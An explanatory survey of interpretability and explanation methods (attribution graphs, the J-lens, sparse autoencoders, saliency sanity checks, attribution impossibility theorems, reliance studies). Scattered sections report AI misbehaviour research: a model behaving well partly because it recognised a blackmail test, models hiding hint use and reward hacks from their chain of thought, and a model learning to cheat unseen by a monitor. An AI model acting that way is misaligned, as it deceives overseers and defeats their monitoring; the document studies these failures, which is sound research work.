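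Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's 2025 work in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The model therefore seems to compute an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer. An attribution over the words of the question could mark "Dallas" and "capital" as important, but it could not show this step.

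The contributions describe the substitute network, so the graph is only a causal hypothesis about the original. Researchers can test it by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the original network, which should change the answer to "Sacramento". When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

| Tool | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
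|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predict a property from activations | Correlation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split activations into nameable features | Correlation, until someone changes a feature |
| Attribution graph | Calculate contributions between features | A causal hypothesis about the original network |
| Patching and ablation | Replace or remove a state | Cause, for the inputs tested |
| Steering | Add a direction | That the direction can cause a behaviour |

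### The villager under the tree

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried several of these tools on VPT, an agent with 250 million weights that plays the video game Minecraft. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of videos of people playing, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts a game by going to the nearest tree and chopping logs.

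The researchers knew that image networks often rely on misleading cues, so they looked for something the agent might mistake for a tree. They tried villagers in brown clothes standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked the villagers but stopped when they ran away. When the researchers fenced a villager in with invisible blocks, the agent punched him to death in about 30% of games. They found this error by staging scenes, as Pfungst did with Hans, and only then looked for its cause inside the network.

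The internal evidence was weaker. The researchers recorded 300 frames in which the agent attacked a villager and then looked up to chop the logs above him. For each frame, they set each of the 8,192 outputs of the agent's attention heads to zero, one at a time. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was undecided, not when the probability was already close to 0% or 100%. The attention heads may still matter in those cases, since other outputs could have compensated for the one removed.

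Steering had a clearer effect. The researchers subtracted the activations for an empty field from those for a picture of a tree, then added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent kept punching the air. When they reversed the sign, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. The direction can therefore control the attack, but the agent could no longer achieve its usual goals, so the change was far from precise. The experiment doesn't show that a villager produces the same internal state as a tree.

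That gap affects how to describe the failure. Jucys and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, which is the right term if the agent learned to hit anything brown under leaves. But the agent would also punch the villager if it wanted wood and mistook the villager for a tree, which would be an error of recognition. In one of the researchers' pictures of the network's activations, there is no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, which fits an error of recognition but doesn't establish it. A better test would be to find a variable for "tree" that the agent uses when it chops wood, and see whether the villager activates it.

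Jucys and colleagues studied one trained copy of one agent, and compare themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. A copy trained from a different random seed might treat the villager differently, so researchers might have to repeat the internal analysis whenever developers retrain a model.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can find and change meaningful variables in a network. The study covers several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each token of text, such a model keeps a vector h that every layer reads and updates. The last layer's version of h determines the scores of all possible next tokens.

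Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates what an intermediate vector disposes the model to say. It uses the slopes of the final vectors, at the same position and all later ones, with respect to the intermediate vector. The researchers average these slopes over positions and a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_intermediate

The method multiplies the current vector by J, applies the model's usual final step, and lists the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words if the occasion arose, even if it is about to say something else.

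When the model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the part orthogonal to both unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions of the same kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected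 if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

An internal variable is more useful for prediction if it plays the same role in many situations. The researchers tested this by making the same kind of swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 types of prompt about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Predictions based on the swap were therefore right about half the time at best. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens.

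The method also found something like a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written the second line, which ended in "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one. Such a plan is closer to an objective than anything a heatmap of the first line could show, but it lasts for only one line.

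Some computations bypass these directions. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage and had to name a famous author who wrote in the same language. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs these directions to report a fact or use it flexibly, but not for well-practised processing.

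One of their experiments addresses the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In the test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 finds out that an executive intends to shut it down and is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

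This suggests that the clean record depended partly on the model recognising the test. Counting its ordinary answers could not have revealed this. The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs. Removing so many directions may also have disturbed its judgement in other ways, so the remaining 7% does not estimate how often it would attempt blackmail in real use.

Researchers at Anthropic produced these results on the company's own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps check the method but not the main experiments. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token and doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. They also report that some of its readouts make no sense to people and that it finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers.

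### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

The J-lens can be useful without capturing everything in a network. Many researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would go further and provide a catalogue of the concepts a model uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoders' features were useful for the practical task of detecting harmful requests.

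The task included jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, using 4,046 examples. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other data sets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier that used only a few features to be less likely to pick up misleading cues than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

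The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution test. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on the training data and the i.i.d. test but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution test. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap, so the features didn't protect against distribution shift as the researchers had hoped.

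Reconstruction error seems to be part of the reason. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on the out-of-distribution test. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information useful for recognising harmful requests.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found in their tests that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of these researchers add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

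Nobody has a list of a real network's true features against which to check those an autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen if a few common features account for most of the variance and the autoencoder misses the rare ones. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are right.

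Defenders reply that sparse autoencoders have a different purpose. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know which property to look for, whereas researchers can use an autoencoder to find properties nobody has thought of. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers learned from the autoencoder's features that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these cues before the final comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from the autoencoder.

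This reply is partly convincing, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods were about as good at finding misleading cues. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that researchers who now dismiss them are overcorrecting. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but still expect autoencoders to help people investigate puzzling behaviour.

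The DeepMind results also support reading internal states, because the method that performed best was a probe of the network's activations. Smith and colleagues suggest using such probes, which need little compute, to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. The probes work for properties that people can label in advance, and an objective that nobody suspects is harder to label.

### What a search can miss

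Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. Researchers can establish that there is a problem by finding a harmful variable and showing that it drives behaviour, but if they find nothing, their tools may just have missed it.

Even an autoencoder that explained 90% of the variance in a network's activations could miss a part that controls what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues found that the component their lens reads never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. In a test with 90 two-step questions, they split each intermediate concept's representation into this component and the rest. Swapping the small component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. That second rate fell to 6% when the researchers kept the small component from changing in response.

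A search with the J-lens might also miss a harmful behaviour if the model carries it out as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens revealed signs of harmful tendencies that researchers had deliberately trained into two models, but they explicitly do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient.

How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how often the method finds a problem that is there. Suppose 10% of models of some kind have a hidden objective, and a scan finds 80% of these objectives and raises no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a hidden objective is

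(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

or about 2%. If the scan finds only 30% of them, the chance is about 7%, hardly lower than before. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models in which they have planted an objective, but objectives that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

Amodei thinks every advance improves people's ability to diagnose problems, so his position doesn't require a perfect scan. Smith and colleagues agree that an approximate understanding could be enough for many purposes, such as debugging a failure. An imperfect scan can also add to the evidence from behavioural tests. If tests miss 30% of hidden objectives, a scan misses 20%, and the two miss them independently, 6% escape both. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that has practised concealing an objective until it does so automatically could pass the tests and also leave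 little for the J-lens to read.

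## Do explanations report what the network computes?

Like a scan of a network's internals, a post-hoc explanation can miss a fault. It can also point to a fault that isn't there. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if it convinces people. If a network diagnoses cancer from a hospital's marker in the image, a heatmap that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight the marker, which would look wrong to a doctor.

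Researchers need explanations because they don't already know what the network computed, so they can't check an explanation against it directly and rely on indirect tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these tests measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so a method can pass one test and fail another.

### Deleting features

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features with the largest shares should change the output most. In a deletion test, researchers remove features in order of their shares and record the output after each step. In an insertion test, they start from a blank input and add the features in the same order.

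The X-ray with a marker and a lesion illustrates the scoring. The network's output was 0.9 with both features, 0.6 with only the marker, 0.3 with only the lesion and 0.1 with neither. Suppose one attribution ranks the marker first and another ranks the lesion first. The areas are measured under straight lines connecting the outputs.

| Ranked first | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
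|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Lesion | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.40 |

A small area is better for deletion and a large one for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.15 for the attribution that ranks the marker first and −0.15 for the other.

Attributions can clearly outperform a random ranking on masking tests. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions on 30 series of sales figures. Masking the highest-ranked positions first made the forecasts deteriorate much faster than masking positions at random, and the result held across five random seeds. But beating chance is a low bar, since a ranking can do so and still misidentify where a shortcut is.

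The results also depend on what replaces the deleted features, since the replacement can itself affect the output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that using noise instead of plausible values, for example, can change which attribution method scores best.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the problem that a network shown only a few highly ranked pixels may stay confident that it sees a horse, but may reach that answer through different internal computations than it used for the whole picture. A test that checks only the output can't detect this difference.

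For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how often the model's answer changes. Counting changed answers is also a choice, and it can miss cases where removing a word greatly lowers an answer's probability but leaves it the most likely answer.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

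Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative slopes as it passes back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These unchanged heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. People had found the heatmaps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

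Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the shares had changed. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs, but fell to about zero with the signs included. The outline survives partly because, with a black baseline, black pixels get a share of zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the heatmap of a random network.

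In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network cannot have learned what distinguishes a 0 from other digits. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and someone could have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures could explain the result. If a picture contains only a digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct heatmaps for the trained and random networks would be similar. They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation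 highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The method passed just as clearly on another task, in which a rectangle or a circle accompanied each digit.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers measure the change. A common measure of how similar two heatmaps A and B are, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

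(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise with a variance of 1, and C is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005. A method that returned random dots would therefore look very sensitive to the weights and get an excellent score.

They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. In deletion-type tests, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done badly on the randomisation test. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the matter, but their point about noise is mathematical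 and anyone can check it.

These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and neither group of critics disputes that explanations should depend on the model. The argument about lower layers also doesn't apply when the whole network is random. For an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a Guided Backpropagation heatmap still reveals very little about what the network has learned.

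### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, they conclude that a patch with an attribution of zero doesn't matter, or that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

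The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares φⱼ add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline inputs X:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, the method gives each feature the same share it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

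Suppose a network's output depends only on the strength of the marker, which is 0.8 in the scan and 0 in the baseline. Two networks both output 0.2 at a strength of 0 and 0.7 at a strength of 0.8. The first network's output climbs to 0.7 by a strength of 0.5 and then stays level, while the second's stays at 0.2 until the strength reaches 0.7 and then rises steeply. Completeness requires the marker's share to be 0.5 in both cases, but fading the marker slightly doesn't change the first network's output and sharply lowers the second's. A third network might output 0.7 at strengths of both 0 and 0.8 and dip in between. The marker then gets a share of zero, even though a small change to it changes the output.

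The proof makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary over some range around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and SHAP and integrated gradients describe linear models correctly.

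Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model that is, and specificity the chance of clearing one that isn't, each for the model on which the user's rule does worst. Under the two assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that correctly flags at least 80% of the models that are sensitive in this sense cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of the others. Flagging 80% of models at random, without using the attribution, would do just as well.

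These attributions are still meaningful despite the theorem. The marker's share of 0.5 correctly describes the difference between the scan and the baseline, and is wrong only if read as the effect of small changes. The plain gradient does describe that effect if the changes are small enough. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on real data may have some further regularity that makes attributions more informative.

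Part of the answer comes from a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, with a = 1 and n = 2, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the slope is 1, so raising x slightly raises the output. If the baseline values of x average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the average baseline output is 0.6. The attribution is then 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which would suggest that raising x lowers the output.

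They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they checked whether attributions could predict the direction of a feature's effect on the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, but people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap, so they may learn more from it than these results suggest.

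Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, and a user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ. A test with n random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

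1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. For ten pixels that change together, a detection rate above 90% would take an estimated 20,000 runs.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the theorem by designing methods that don't meet its conditions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that is deliberately neither complete nor linear. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show the method is faithful.

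*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that a ranking of correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in a loan application, can't have all the properties people want, including both faithfulness and stability. Retraining models with a different random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked highest in 68% of 77 public data sets. Both rankings could still be correct, because the two models may have relied on different features. An explanation of one model may therefore not apply to a retrained copy.

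### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a fault into the network themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network flawed if adding the same cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if each cue did so less than 10% of the time.

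When a flawed network processes a tagged image, a correct heatmap would mark only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual heatmaps were to this ideal, measured by SSIM. Values above 0.75 count as high similarity and values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak. The last column gives the same comparison for a normal network, which ignores the tag.

| Task and method | Flawed network | Normal network |
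|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knee, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

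The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the network didn't. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks resembled the ideal slightly more than those of flawed networks did. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to think the network was flawed. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, was the best method here at finding a known cue, but also among the most prone to false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

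To imitate a user who doesn't suspect a cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps for images without the cue. For bone age, the similarity was about 0.35 to 0.39 with most methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because those heatmaps did differ. But a user normally has only one network, so they can't make this comparison, and a heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

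They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed network was 4. Among people who weren't warned about possible cues, it fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

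*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Heatmaps have also led researchers to cues they didn't suspect, such as the source tag on the horse pictures and the padding around the aeroplanes. In both cases the cue was visible and the researchers had pictures that contained it. These seem to be the conditions under which heatmaps can reveal new cues.

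Researchers can also use known edits to test explanations of a language model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to sparse autoencoder features, using 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a small edit. SHAP ranked an affected feature above a randomly chosen one about 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but 52% of the time, barely better than chance, when the edit removed something.

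All these tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but people can also manipulate explanations on purpose.

### When the user accepts every explanation

Even perfectly faithful explanations can leave a shortcut undiscovered. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a trained network and a few pictures from someone else. The network recognises horses by a source tag, but none of the user's pictures has one. The heatmaps correctly show that the network relies on the horses in these pictures, so the user accepts every heatmap. The network later classifies a cat with a tag as a horse.

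Their remedy is to weaken whatever the accepted explanations did not cover. For each weight in a layer, they look for a new value that keeps the explanations close to the accepted ones while making the network less responsive overall. In the simplest case, this means choosing w to minimise

E[a²] (w − w_old)² + λw²

where a is the activation that the weight multiplies, the average E runs over the clean pictures, and λ sets how strongly to prune. The solution is

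w = w_old · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

With λ = 1, a unit that responds strongly to horses, with an average squared activation of 9, keeps 90% of its influence. A unit that responds only to tags has an activation of 0 on the clean pictures, so it loses all its influence. This works even if nobody knows that the tags exist. However, a unit for a rare but legitimate feature, with an average squared activation of 0.25, keeps only 20%.

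A single unit may respond to both horses and tags, so Linhardt and colleagues developed a second version. It uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of activation across units in the clean pictures, then weakens the patterns that hardly occur there.

Both versions of pruning were tested by putting the cue on every test image. One network had learned to recognise handwritten 8s partly from a small mark in the corner, and it lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the mark. After pruning, the mark made almost no difference. On photographs of skin lesions, where the cue was coloured patches, no method removed the problem completely. The second version of pruning was the only method that raised accuracy on patched images by more than ten percentage points, and it maintained accuracy on clean images. Further training on clean photographs hardly helped, which suggests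 that removing a cue from the training images isn't enough to stop a network from using it.

Pruning didn't always help. When the cue was a grey frame that made the network favour "mountain bike", no method improved accuracy on the altered pictures, perhaps because the network had relied on the frame only slightly. Users also can't choose λ directly, since they can't measure the effect of a cue they have never seen. Linhardt and colleagues suggest pruning as strongly as possible while losing no more than 1% to 5% of the accuracy on clean pictures. A hospital would have to decide whether to accept a few more wrong diagnoses to protect against a fault that may not exist.

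### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is an explanation in text rather than a heatmap. Anyone can read it, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers measured how often models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A or a file that appears to contain the answer key. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

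Further training to get the answers right raised these rates at first, but they levelled off well below 50%. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where an unintended trick earned the reward. The models learned to use the trick almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of all cases and admits it 25% of the time. If the text says nothing, the chance that it used the hint is still

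(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

An admission is much stronger evidence, as long as models rarely claim to have used a hint that they ignored.

The best argument for reading the reasoning anyway is that these hints were easy to use. A model can pick answer A without writing anything about the professor, but it may be unable to plan a long, difficult task without working through it in text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the models they tested had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read that reasoning.

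In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught much more of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have to be careful about training on it.

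For this purpose the text only needs to be monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell from it whether the model is doing the thing they are worried about, even if it leaves out parts of the computation. Monitorability can change between models, and in September 2026 OpenAI stated that it had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A detection rate measured on an earlier model may therefore be too high for a newer one.

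Researchers can also compare a model's stated reasoning with its internal states. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5. In the runs where the model wrote that the situation was a test, its stated reasoning matched the internal evidence. In the other runs, someone who read only the text would not have known that the model might have recognised the test.

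## Do explanations help people trust the right outputs?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. An accurate heatmap of a network's diagnosis helps only if it leads doctors to accept more of the right diagnoses or fewer of the wrong ones. Researchers test this by comparing the decisions people make with and without explanations.

### Trusting more and trusting better

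Many studies test whether explanations increase trust. A different goal is calibrated reliance, which means following a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. This applies the idea of warranted trust to single outputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that doctors can fail at this by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice (under-reliance).

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. People who reject wrong advice get the case right.

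| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 72 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 79 |
| Explanation that improves calibration | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 87 |
| Following all advice | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. They catch fewer errors than before, but make nine more correct decisions because most of the advice is right. In general, if a model is right with probability a and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount d, accuracy changes by

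a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

Here that is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. So an experiment that reports only accuracy can't show whether people got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### Exposing a bad classifier

The best-known evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

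The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had got eight right and misclassified one husky in snow and one wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

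| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment could not show whether explanations would make them suspicious of good classifiers too.

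Another experiment in the same paper did include a better classifier. Two classifiers sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied on cues such as authors' names, many of which the researchers had removed from the other's training data. The first scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of websites (57.3% against 69.0%), so someone who went by the test score would have chosen the worse classifier.

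Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of a few of each program's decisions. With either of two explanation methods, they were good at picking the program that would do better in the real world. In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse program should ignore. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes and clearly improved the program's accuracy on the websites.

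These people were judging a whole model, and one bad reason can be enough to reject it. A doctor who already uses a model has to judge individual outputs, and even a model with no obvious fault makes mistakes.

### Accepting wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people advised by the AI with 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy.

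Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, which either LIME or a person had selected. For the logic questions, a person wrote a short argument for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

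On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding LIME's highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

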